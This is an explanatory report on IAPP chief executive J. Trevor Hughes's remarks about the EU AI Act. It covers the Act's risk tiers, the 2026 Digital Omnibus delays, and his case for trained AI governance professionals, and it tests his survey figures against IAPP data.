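# J. Trevor Hughes on the EU AI Act and European AI Regulation

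## Who is J. Trevor Hughes, and what does the EU AI Act require?

J. Trevor Hughes is the president and chief executive of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a not-for-profit membership body for people who work on data protection and, increasingly, the governance of artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties take effect in stages that run to 2028. Hughes does not make or enforce this law, but his remarks on it are of interest because many of the people who must apply it in companies and public bodies belong to the IAPP. He also saw the same profession grow around the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an earlier European law that has applied since 2018.

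Hughes is from Canada and earned his law degree at the University of Maine, where he still teaches as an adjunct professor. According to his IAPP profile, he was previously executive director of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group for online advertising companies, and of the Email Sender and Provider Coalition, an industry group for firms that send email on behalf of clients. He therefore knows privacy rules from the side of the businesses that have to follow them. He has also testified on privacy and surveillance before the US Congress, the Federal Trade Commission and the British Parliament. On a panel in India in February 2026, he said he started in the field in 1995 or 1996 and recalled that the main topic in the late 1990s was how to regulate cookies (transcript in Digital Watch, *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, 2026).

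The IAPP dates from 2000, when it had fewer than 300 members. In March 2025, Hughes told the UK's All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers, that it had 88,000 members in 150 countries. APPG AI's *From Digital Entropy to Digital Responsibility* (2025) is the record of that meeting, though the association's own blurb at the back gives the figure as "over 85,000". The IAPP runs conferences, publishes news and research, and offers training and exams. It has issued more than 45,000 professional certifications. According to Hughes, its staff noticed around 2022 that conference sessions on AI were filling up, and after the launch of ChatGPT the association set up an AI governance centre, a conference, a training course and a certification for people who work in the field. It therefore has a commercial interest in laws that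 create a need for such people.

The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral". Hughes told the parliamentarians that it does not lobby or campaign, and the association applies the same principle to its events. The *Keynote speakers* page for its 2025 European conference lists in-house lawyers from Anthropic and OpenAI alongside a European commissioner and Ireland's former data protection commissioner. This neutrality makes it hard to tell what Hughes thinks of the AI Act, because he seldom says whether a law is good. His six-page statement from March 2025 mentions the Act once, in a remark on its influence, without praise or complaint. Readers have to infer his views from what he emphasises and the comparisons he chooses, and it is easy to read too much into either. Hughes and the IAPP do depart from neutrality in holding that organisations need trained professionals to carry out digital rules,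 whatever those rules turn out to be.

### How the Act works

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use, and imposes stricter duties where a use could do more harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The same language model may be subject to almost no duties when it is used to draft a menu, but many when it is used to rank job applicants.

Those duties fall on two main parties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes "providers" as the developers of AI systems and "deployers" as their users. These users are organisations or professionals, and the Act does not treat someone who plays with a chatbot at home as a deployer. A software company that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer who uses it on applications is a deployer. The provider of a high-risk system does most of the paperwork, while the deployer must use the system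 as instructed and keep a competent person in charge of it.

Article 5 bans outright the practices at the top of the scale. There were originally eight, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026). They include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.

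The law centres on high-risk systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Shumaker's *EU AI Act*, another law firm's alert, gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and keep monitoring it after sale. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm are exempt, but the provider must document why it thinks a system qualifies and register it in an EU database.

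Below this level, the Act mostly requires transparency. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers must disclose deepfakes, and providers of generative systems must mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable format. Lawyers usually call these systems "limited-risk". Everything else, from spam filters to most video games, is "minimal risk" and carries no specific duties, though providers and deployers have a general duty to see to their staff's AI literacy.

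The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can serve many purposes, so they don't fit easily into rules based on how AI is used. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

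*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for a breach of the duty to mark synthetic content. The second maximum also applies to most other breaches. In each case, the higher of the two amounts applies, except for smaller companies, which face the lower.

### From the vote of 2024 to the Digital Omnibus

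The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. In *European Parliament approves landmark AI Act, looks ahead to implementation*, a report for the IAPP, Andrews described the vote as largely procedural because the member states had unanimously backed the text in February, after France, Germany, Austria and Italy dropped their resistance. Parliament had first wanted to ban AI-powered biometric cameras but settled for restrictions, which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, criticised for having too many exemptions. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act was published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. It entered into force on 1 August.

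The Act was to apply in stages. The definitions, the bans and the literacy duty began to apply on 2 February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models and the provisions on penalties followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for each member state to name its supervisory authorities. Most of the remaining rules, including the duties for Annex III systems, were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

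That last step did not happen as planned. On 19 November 2025, before the Act's main duties had begun, the European Commission proposed amending it, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. (In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a law that amends several others at once.) Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, in a statement that the EU's diplomatic service republished as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Commentary that treats the Digital Omnibus on AI as a proposal is therefore out of date.

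Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets the old dates beside the new ones. The main ones are these:

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, definitions, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models, penalties | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Marking of synthetic content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
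| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the regulation's preamble, the legislators attributed the delay to late national authorities and to late technical standards, which providers can use to show that they comply. The Future of Privacy Forum reported about a year after the deadline that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the contact point for their authorities, while three more countries were awaiting a final national decision.

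Many systems have a longer reprieve than the table shows. If a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The omnibus also changed some of the Act's substance. Only the new ban clearly tightens the rules. It covers providers who sell a system meant for making such images, or whose system foreseeably and repeatably produces them because it lacks reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for that purpose. The omnibus also softened the literacy duty. Organisations once had to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, and now they have to support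 its development without having to guarantee any particular level. Under strict conditions, providers and deployers of all kinds of AI may now process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. The Act had allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Machinery is now covered by its own product law instead of directly by the Act. Mid-sized companies gained some of the relief already open to small ones. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model.

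None of this changed the Act's basic design. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* found that the proposal left the risk-based structure and the categories unchanged, and the Future of Privacy Forum reached much the same conclusion about the final text.

In early December 2026, a company in the EU must follow the original bans, the literacy duty, the rules for general-purpose models, the transparency duties and the two provisions that began to apply on 2 December. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that one of those two, the ban on so-called nudification, is now in effect. The high-risk duties, which make up most of the law and cause most of the worry about it, do not apply yet.

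### The sources for Hughes's views

Hughes made both of his fullest public statements before this settlement. He addressed the parliamentarians on 13 March 2025, before there was an omnibus proposal. The proposal was still under negotiation when he moderated the panel in India on 20 February 2026, so his remarks about it there refer to a draft.

The secretariat of the parliamentary group describes its document as a "creative transcript" and warns that it leaves points out. The document is also loosely edited. It gives two different room numbers for the meeting and puts 13 March 2025 on a Monday, when it was a Thursday. In the remarks of Isabelle Roccia, the IAPP's managing director for Europe, what must have been "the AI Act" appears as "the AIX", with a note explaining that AIX is a family of Unix operating systems. The pages covering Hughes's statement are smooth and coherent, and they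 are probably a fair guide to his argument, but his exact words are less certain. The secretariat added a list of recommended actions after his statement, and some of them, such as a call for more diversity in the profession, do not appear in the speech.

The transcript of the Indian panel reads like raw speech recognition. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, becomes "Alex Reed-Gibbons", Hughes's sentence about policy neutrality is nonsense, and his question about the Act's influence abroad breaks off in the middle. Digital Watch, which follows digital policy, also printed a long summary above the transcript, which should not be quoted as Hughes's words. The summary says he closed the session with a story about electricity in the White House, but he told it at the start. Hughes was the moderator, so much of what he said was questions to other people,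 which are weak evidence of his own views.

Beyond these two texts, there is little record of what Hughes has said on the subject. The IAPP lists dozens of his appearances, including the closing session of its 2025 AI governance conference in Europe and talks in Dublin, Cork and the Netherlands in late 2024, but it gives only the titles. It also publishes many articles about the AI Act by other people, including Andrews's report on the 2024 vote, but these are not statements by Hughes, its chief executive.

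## What does Hughes say about the Act's risk-based approach and its delay?

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the Act, Hughes moderated a live discussion of it on LinkedIn. The IAPP's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the web page for the broadcast, has the subtitle "A major moment in the digital world". The listed guests were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Emma Redmond, a privacy lawyer at OpenAI. The IAPP's *What to consider after the AI Act passes* (2024), a notice from 11 March, gave the discussion's subject as the law's effect on AI governance around the world. It also announced a second broadcast on 15 March with Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered the Act through Parliament. Neither page quotes Hughes, and the subtitle is little evidence of his opinion, since supporters and opponents of the law could both have called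 its passage a major moment.

The main available source for Hughes's views on the Act's design and delay is the panel he moderated at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026, nearly two years later.

### "Dialed back a little bit"

Hughes began by tracing the summit series' changing names, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England to the AI Action Summit in Paris and then the AI Impact Summit, where he was speaking. He recalled that the EU was still negotiating the AI Act at the time of Bletchley. Now the Act was "not yet fully implemented" and already the subject of an omnibus package, with some of its expectations "being dialed back a little bit", according to the Digital Watch transcript. Hughes said there "clearly is a deregulatory mood in the air", and mentioned broad criticism of rules that might hold back growth and how little anyone at the summit had said about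 new laws.

Host governments choose the names of summits, so the names are slight evidence of a change in policy. Events in Brussels are better evidence. Lazaro Cabrera (2025), in *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk*, traced the pressure on the law to September 2024, a month after it entered into force, when Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, cited it as a burden on the technology sector in his report on European competitiveness. In a blog post, *Privacy and AI Deregulation is the Wrong Answer*, TeachPrivacy blamed the Trump administration for much of the wider movement and complained that the EU had "caught the virus". Hughes described the mood without using either of these terms or saying whether he shared it.

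"A little bit" fairly described the draft's effect on the substance of the law, which Kennedys found largely unchanged, but it describes the sixteen-month delay to the Annex III duties less accurately.

At an IAPP retreat in 2025, before the Commission had proposed anything, the Irish MEP Michael McNamara said some delay was acceptable because companies needed time and needed to know what they had to comply with. But he warned that a long delay would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". Duball (2025) reported his remarks for the IAPP in *Navigate 2025*. McNamara later became one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the omnibus.

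Hughes attended several European events where the delay was discussed, but the published accounts report little of what he said. Forvis Mazars' *Key takeaways from IAPP AI Governance Global Europe 2025* (2025) includes a photograph of him at the May 2025 Dublin conference but none of his remarks. RegHorizon's *Dialogue as Infrastructure* mentions a conversation with him at the 2026 Dublin conference about links between the IAPP's members and Switzerland. In Copenhagen on 7 May 2026, he gave a talk on trust in innovation. The abstract, V2 Security's *A Call to Action*, lists "the history of technological innovation and societal response" as a topic, which sounds close to what he had told the audience in India.

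Hughes's colleagues said more, but their views can't be taken as his. After the 2025 Dublin conference, Roccia (2025), in *A view from Brussels*, described the risk-based approach as a way for governments to calibrate oversight to harm, and reported that the Act's staggered timetable had been very helpful. She listed the lack of practical guidance and the number of authorities involved among the biggest difficulties. That November, the IAPP's congress in Brussels coincided with the release of the omnibus proposal. Joe Jones, the association's research director, moderated the opening panel. According to GRIP's *IAPP EU Data Congress 2025* (2025), Anu Talus, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, told the panel that she welcomed the attempt to reduce complexity but insisted that the core principles of data protection "must remain untouched".

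### Risk without a law

In India, Hughes contrasted the deregulatory mood with what he saw around the venue, where "just about every second banner or poster" mentioned trust, safety or privacy. The Indian government's principles for AI, which it calls sutras, were also largely about trust and safety. "So do we care or not?" he asked. He also asked whether this was really a deregulatory moment, or whether people had "just gotten quiet about the need for guardrails". His wording suggests that he thinks the need is real.

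Hughes himself answered that, for business, "risk exists regardless of whether there's a law in place or not", so companies have to respond to it. He illustrated this with a story about the White House first getting electricity in 1891. President Benjamin Harrison and his wife Caroline were terrified of the light switches, so they hired Ike Hoover, an electrician from the Edison Company, to operate them. Hughes concluded that "we won't use it if we don't trust it".

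The story explains why a company selling AI should want its customers' trust, but not who should provide the grounds for that trust. The Harrisons did have electric light, because they paid someone who understood it to work the switch. Amanda Craig, who runs responsible AI policy at Microsoft, added that AI changes so fast that people may worry about where to find the switch next week, so they need confidence in a governance process that keeps up with the technology, as well as in today's product.

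Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology agreed that trust drives adoption, but she gave the law a larger role in creating it. People can drive without understanding engines, she said, because product liability and other laws spare them from having to judge each car themselves. She also pointed out that businesses buying AI worry about it partly because they are the ones likely to be sued if it fails. This weakens Hughes's claim somewhat, because much of the risk a company faces without an AI act comes from other laws. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a similar point at the 2025 retreat, naming consumer protection, tort and product liability among the laws that already apply to AI.

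John Edwards, the UK's Information Commissioner, also relied on existing law. Britain has no general AI act, but he saw no gap for the AI applications now available. Data protection law applies wherever technology processes personal data, and his office had published guidance on how the law's principles apply to, for example, training a model. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, has similarly argued that the GDPR is more likely than the AI Act to govern everyday uses of AI, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Ireland's AI Regulator Role Gets a Hard Look at Dublin Tech Summit*. But Edwards was defending a law that his own office enforces, and he limited his claim to the present. His claim also doesn't support the idea that companies can manage without legal duties, since two of his main examples, data protection by design and impact assessments, are obligations under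 the GDPR.

Hughes gave a good reason for such obligations. Companies want to persuade consumers that they are trustworthy, "but by what metric?" A common standard lets a careful company show that it differs from a careless one. The banners he had counted can't show this, since a company can print "trust" on one whether or not it has tested its product.

Market pressure is weakest where the person harmed is not the customer. Givens gave the example of hiring. The employer buys the software, but the applicant bears the harm and can't take her business elsewhere. American law already forbids discrimination against job applicants, so software that ignores the CVs of people over a certain age is illegal. But an applicant who never hears back can't know what the software did. Even if she goes to court, she will struggle to prove her case, whereas discrimination by a person in the HR department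 has historically been easier to prove. Givens therefore wanted disclosure rules and impact assessments for high-risk uses, to make the existing law enforceable.

Rossen told the retreat that companies had "huge incentives" to take the dangers of AI seriously regardless of regulation, and cited the safety frameworks that large developers have adopted. But he also said nobody in industry regards broad self-regulation as responsible. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, rejected it outright because AI affects fundamental rights. He preferred a flexible legal framework that regulators would develop closely with companies.

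The delay gives companies sixteen more months without the high-risk duties, but it may be only a limited test of Hughes's claim. Casovan (2026), who runs the IAPP's AI governance centre, reported from Dublin in the June 2026 *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that practitioners were still very focused on the Act and thought December 2027 left them little time. They were attending a conference on the subject, so they were probably more diligent than most, and they were preparing for a law with a fixed date. She also reported that business units often deploy AI tools before their companies have any formal governance, and that employees bring in their own. Those companies face the risk Hughes described, but not all of them have acted on it.

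### Regulating before the harm is known

Later in the session, Hughes said it is "tremendously challenging" to understand a technology's harms before people have adopted it widely. He first called this "prescriptive" regulation and later corrected himself to "prospective". A rule can be prospective, meaning written early, without being prescriptive, meaning detailed, and vice versa.

His example was the cookie, the small file a website stores in a visitor's browser, which privacy specialists are still debating after more than 25 years. Consent banners are painful to implement, and he was "not entirely sure" that they produce the results people hoped for. In the transcript, he then states that "we" had identified the worst harm and dedicated resources to it appropriately. In context, he was almost certainly doubting this too, and the speech recognition split his sentence in two.

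The cookie banner, however, is not an ideal example of prospective regulation, because the EU introduced its consent requirement in 2009, when cookies had been in use for about fifteen years. Lawmakers had plenty of time to observe the technology and still chose a remedy that satisfied almost nobody.

Givens made a related objection near the end of the panel. "We didn't misdiagnose the harm," she said, but the remedy was a mistake because it left users to protect themselves by reading disclosures they had no time for, in a market that gave them little real choice. Hughes had made a similar point earlier, when Edwards proposed replacing the emphasis on consent with "agency", meaning that people should be able to withdraw and delete their data later. Hughes recalled a professor who had described "burden-shifting wrenches in the law". He said consent was one of these because it moved much of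 the burden to the individual, and agency might move it back to those who should be accountable. By this standard the AI Act does better than the cookie rules, since it places its main duties on providers and deployers.

The harder question for the Act is whether lawmakers can correctly sort uses by expected harm. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, told Andrews in 2024 that the list of high-risk systems was still vague. He thought an imperfect text was better than none, as long as it did not stay unchanged for many years. *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an op-ed from the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, is more critical. It notes that the Act treated chatbots outside the high-risk areas as a typical lower-risk case, and that they have since become the focus of lawsuits over intellectual property and claims of psychosis. The author wonders whether the law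 restricted innovation "while harm slithered through".

This is a real weakness, though the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models partly address it. The ban on "nudification" systems addresses a clearer example of a harm that the original Act missed. The objection is weaker for much of Annex III, which covers harms such as discrimination in hiring that were familiar long before automation. Craig said that Microsoft reviews "sensitive uses" for effects on people's life opportunities, psychological or physical harm, and effects on human rights. These overlap heavily with the EU's concerns, and she acknowledged that existing law helps identify the harms.

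Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner at Singapore's data protection authority, described an alternative to a single general law. Singapore legislates where the harm is clear, as when it banned deepfakes of candidates during elections, and it has laws on online harms and scams. Elsewhere it relies mostly on sector-specific rules and voluntary principles. For social media, a broad statute provides the legal basis for codes of practice, which regulators can update more easily than the statute itself. Wong thought that countries were beginning to agree on the main types of AI harm, but that it was difficult to write very prescriptive rules while that agreement was still forming.

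The EU's method is closer to this than it first appears. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, a 2025 law review article, calls the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and technical standards as the "softer belly". The Act leaves much of the detail to these standards, which can change without a new vote in Parliament. But the article warns that this arrangement threatens both the substance of the law and its legitimacy. Relying on standards also made the timetable fragile, as the delay showed.

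Hughes did not conclude from this that the Act was a mistake. After Givens described the hiring problem, he called it a good example of the clear harm that Wong had said should trigger regulation, and said that additional rules "might be helpful" there. He then said the panel agreed on the value of trust and safety but not on the need for more regulation yet, "with the exception perhaps of a few scenarios" of high risk or identifiable harm. He was cautiously reporting other people's views, but the exception is close to the principle behind Annex III.

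## What does Hughes think the Act demands of organisations?

Hughes's March 2025 statement to the UK parliamentary group is his fullest account of the work that digital laws create. It doesn't go through the AI Act's duties, so applying it to the Act involves some inference.

### Laws need people to carry them out

Hughes began with the flexible film of the late nineteenth century, which made cameras small enough to hide, so a stranger could take someone's picture unnoticed. Two American law partners, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, responded in 1890 with "The Right to Privacy", a law review article in which they argued for a right "to be let alone". Hughes concluded from this history that when technology creates new harms or changes what people expect, the law has to change too. He added that when the law changes, somebody has to build "the structures that give life to the law", according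 to the APPG AI transcript, by which he meant professionals, resources and technology inside organisations.

The story supports the first step better than the second. For most of a century before companies had privacy departments, Americans enforced their new privacy rights largely by suing. Hughes's second step fits laws like the GDPR and the AI Act, which require an organisation to assess risks, keep records and supervise its systems before anyone has complained, and a court can't do that work for it.

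He had made the same point more bluntly in May 2023, when the IAPP launched its AI Governance Center. He said risk frameworks and an AI bill of rights were essential, "but none of it means anything if there aren't people inside organizations" to do the work (Tech Brew, *Big Tech execs to advise on 'upskilling' for AI governance*, 2023).

### Digital entropy

When Hughes and his colleagues travelled to promote the programme after its launch, companies and public bodies kept making the same complaint. AI raises questions of privacy, competition, intellectual property, consumer safety and discrimination all at once, but most organisations had given these subjects to separate teams with no common way of managing risk. A privacy and AI leader in London compared his situation to an operating theatre where the surgeon, nurse and anaesthetist all want the best for the patient, but are not allowed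 to talk and "speak different languages".

The IAPP named this disorder "digital entropy", after the second law of thermodynamics, which Hughes summarised as the tendency of all systems towards disorder. He told the parliamentarians that the law was not immutable, because new energy can restore order. Physicists would say the law is immutable, but it applies to isolated systems, and an organisation that can hire and train people is not isolated. Hughes had used stronger language in September 2024, when the IAPP published its first report on the subject. The press release (IAPP, 2024) quotes him on the "massive disorder and a lack of structure" in private and public responses to digital risks. He urged organisations to appoint leaders to deal with it.

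That report sorted organisations into three stages of maturity, which Kanthasamy later summarised for IAPP members in *The increasing need to address digital governance*. In an "analog" organisation, each team looks after its own field without a defined common approach. An "augmented" organisation links the teams through shared processes and structures, such as a committee. An "aligned" organisation has streamlined these into a single approach.

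Hughes said very few organisations would put themselves in the top stage. He was relying on the IAPP's 2024 research, which drew on interviews with more than 20 senior decision-makers and the IAPP's annual member survey. A year later, the at-a-glance edition of the IAPP's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025) put 35% of organisations in the analog stage, 48% in the augmented stage and 17% in the aligned stage, which is the top one. That is a small minority, though not quite "very few". The full report (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) used answers from more than 600 people in 45 countries and territories. Kanthasamy doubted that every organisation should hurry to the top stage, since the right choice depends on the type of organisation, its leaders' wishes and its competitors.

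The IAPP's more recent account of the problem is less consistent. In *Digital governance in 2026*, LaLonde (2026) wrote that entropy had "only intensified" and that the silos between privacy, cybersecurity, AI and other fields had "effectively collapsed". The second claim is hard to reconcile with a survey from the previous year in which over a third of organisations still worked in silos.

On 21 May 2025, Hughes moderated a panel on this subject that opened CPDP, an annual data protection conference in Brussels. CPDP's programme, *Responding to Digital Responsibility*, lists questions about how regulators cope with overlapping powers and how companies manage risk when their duties are scattered across departments. The speakers included Aura Salla, a Finnish MEP, and L'Oréal's head of data privacy. *Talk at CPDP.ai 2025 Conference*, a short note by the panellist Le Goff, confirms the topics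 but doesn't report what Hughes said. The panel therefore shows little more than that he considered the problem important in Europe.

### An example: a bank buys a credit-scoring system

Hughes did not work through a case, but a bank that buys software to score individual loan applicants can serve as an example. Under the AI Act, the bank is the deployer of a high-risk system and the vendor is the provider. The GDPR already applies because the bank processes applicants' personal data. The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply from December 2027.

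*EU Digital Laws* (2026), the IAPP's chart of overlaps between the two laws, pairs many of the duties below. It dates from April 2026, before the omnibus became law, so a real bank would have to check the amended text. The laws mostly let the bank decide who does what, and the last column shows one plausible arrangement.

| Task | Duty under the AI Act | Duty under the GDPR | Department |
|---|---|---|---|
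| Assess the risks before use | Assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the authority | Assess the effect on data protection | Privacy, with legal |
| Keep people in control | Appoint trained overseers with real authority | Avoid fully automated decisions, unless an exception applies | Lending |
| Inform applicants | Tell them that the bank uses a high-risk system in decisions about them | Explain the use of their data and give meaningful information about automated decisions | Legal and customer service |
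| Keep records | Retain the system's logs | Maintain a record of data processing | IT and privacy |
| Look after the data | Use relevant, representative input data where the bank controls it | Keep personal data accurate and secure | Data and security teams |
| Watch the system in use | Follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents | Report personal data breaches | Risk management and security |

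Most private companies escape the fundamental rights assessment, but the Act specifically requires it of deployers that score people's creditworthiness.

The departments can't do these jobs independently. Suppose the lending department says its loan officers make the final decision, and the privacy office tells applicants so. If the officers approve whatever the software recommends, the notice is misleading and there is no real human oversight. The privacy office won't find this out from the vendor's contract, so someone has to watch how the officers work.

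IT must keep the system's logs so the bank can trace what the system did, but the logs may contain personal data, which complicates requests to see or erase that data, according to the IAPP chart. The bank could also change its legal role by accident. According to Bloomberg Government's *Europe's Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025), companies that buy an AI system and substantially modify it may find themselves "wearing different hats". If the bank's data team retrained the model on customer data, the bank might take on a provider's duties without the team realising that it had to tell the lawyers.

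### The unicorn

Hughes told the parliamentarians that organisations will not find one person with expertise in cybersecurity, data protection, AI governance, algorithmic discrimination, consumer protection and safety. He called such a person "a unicorn". He wanted organisations to bring in people from neighbouring fields and retrain them, because he thought there was no time to wait for a new profession to form. The IAPP had taken 25 years to build its membership, which he still thought too small for data protection alone, and AI was moving faster.

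He regards privacy staff as the obvious candidates. He told Tech Brew that they have "massively transferable skills" but must learn about bias, discriminatory outcomes, content moderation and intellectual property. The bank's privacy officer, for example, probably knows how to run an impact assessment but not how to test whether the scores are less accurate for one group of applicants.

The privacy lawyer Omer Tene, a friend of Hughes, once suggested that the two fields perhaps shouldn't mingle as much as Hughes wanted, according to a column in the association's Canadian newsletter (IAPP, 2025). The columnist suspected Tene was playing devil's advocate and thought events had since proved Hughes right.

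Retraining has not yet solved the language problem between lawyers and engineers. At the June 2026 conference in Dublin, Casovan was still asking how a company's chief lawyer could work fluently with an AI engineer to verify compliance. Barry Scannell told her panel that if technical standards are to define compliance, lawyers must get comfortable in "deeply technical territory" and engineers must get comfortable with the law.

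### Where the figures come from

Hughes said IAPP data showed that over 50% of organisations give responsibility for AI risk to the privacy or data protection leader. He had told Tech Brew almost exactly the same thing two years earlier. The launch announcement from that month, IAPP (2023), cites a report with the consultancy FTI, which found that over 50% of respondents designing an approach to AI governance were building it on their privacy programme. That is a different finding, because a company can build on its privacy programme and still put somebody else in charge of AI risk.

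The best match for his claim is in the IAPP's 2024 survey, which ran from April to May and drew more than 670 responses from 45 countries and territories. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found in *Privacy Governance Report 2024* that 55% of privacy professionals worked in teams with some responsibility for AI governance. But Fuelle and Sentinella (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, found from other questions in the same survey that the privacy team had primary responsibility in only 22% of organisations. Legal and compliance teams also had primary responsibility in 22%, and IT in 17%. "Over half" is therefore about right for privacy teams with some responsibility for AI governance, but much too high for those that lead it.

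His other figure needs a larger correction. According to the transcript, over 80% of responding members said that "AI issues" had come to them in the past two years. Kanthasamy and colleagues found that about 80% of privacy teams had gained extra responsibilities, but the question covered a dozen fields, including cybersecurity, consumer protection and intellectual property. For AI alone, the figure was the same 55%.

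The sample also favours his argument. The IAPP surveyed its own members, most of whom come from privacy, so they were likely to notice privacy departments taking on AI work. Even so, when asked which departments would take on more AI governance, respondents named security (53%) and IT (52%) almost as often as privacy (57%). Only 24% of respondents' organisations were headquartered in Europe, and 23% of respondents said the AI Act did not apply to theirs.

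However, Fuelle and Sentinella report that 52% of respondents to the same survey were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, and only 14% were not at all confident. The confident share rose to 67% where the privacy team was in charge, and Fuelle and Sentinella concluded that privacy teams were probably among the better choices to lead the work. This is weak evidence, because people were rating their own organisations, often their own departments, and they answered before the Act had appeared in the Official Journal.

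Hughes gave no calculation for his estimate that the world needs "tens of thousands, if not hundreds of thousands" of AI governance professionals. It is plausible if it includes everyone who does some of the work. Organisations in the survey expected to have to assign an average of 9.8 people to AI governance over the following year, so 10,000 similar organisations would need nearly 100,000. Only 10 of 671 respondents said they needed nobody. But only 8% of organisations were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time. Most of the need was apparently for existing employees to take on more work, which fits Hughes's call for retraining better than the idea of a large new profession.

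### The IAPP's interest

The IAPP sells the training that Hughes recommends and advertises it on its *AI Governance Center* page as the answer to a "rapidly growing need" for professionals. Fuelle and Sentinella's report includes a testimonial from a technology company manager that the IAPP's AI certification "stands out when recruiting new staff". Fuelle works for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

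This interest doesn't make the claim false, but some of the IAPP's own data don't fit it well. When asked what made AI governance difficult, 49% of respondents cited a poor understanding of the technology within their organisation, and 49% cited a poor understanding of their compliance obligations. People evidently need to learn more, but only 13% cited a lack of professional training or certification.

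There is also some evidence from outside the association. ISACA, a professional body that also sells certifications, reports its survey in *63 percent of privacy professionals find their jobs more stressful now*. The share of respondents who said their technical privacy teams were understaffed fell from 54% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, and the share for legal and compliance roles fell from 44% to 38%. The median privacy team also shrank from nine people to eight. The shortage in privacy is real but seems to be easing, although this is little evidence about AI skills.

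Hughes's case also depends on what the law requires. The IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now*, an essay the association lists among his contributions, warned while the Act was still in draft that without people to apply them, "rules are reduced to just words", and that waiting for the laws to take effect would delay protections needed now. According to the essay, the IAPP was unprepared for the growth in demand once regulators began requiring organisations to designate qualified people for privacy compliance. The GDPR obliges many organisations to appoint a data protection officer.

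The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's data protection officer. The essay cited the draft's requirement that the people overseeing high-risk systems have the necessary competence, training and authority, which is also in the final law. But a bank can meet it by training a few loan officers, and the omnibus has since weakened the broader duty on AI literacy. The Act will probably create less demand for a distinct profession than the GDPR did, even if it creates plenty of work.

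### Reusing the work done for the GDPR

Companies' accounts of their preparations mostly support Hughes's view that privacy teams are a good starting point. Janine McKelvey, a senior lawyer at BT, told the same parliamentary meeting that the telecoms company had expanded its privacy impact assessments to include questions about ethics and human rights, and was building on its GDPR records to make an inventory of its AI. IBM adapted a system it had built to track privacy assessments and GDPR compliance, according to Fuelle and Sentinella. The head of Jus Mundi, a legal search company, told Bloomberg Government that using its existing compliance team let it prepare early without feeling that it was spending much more.

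Alesya Nasimova, head of privacy at the financial technology company Brex, recommended combining the assessments that the two laws require where they overlap. Our bank could use one form for both of its impact assessments, as long as it covered everything each law requires.

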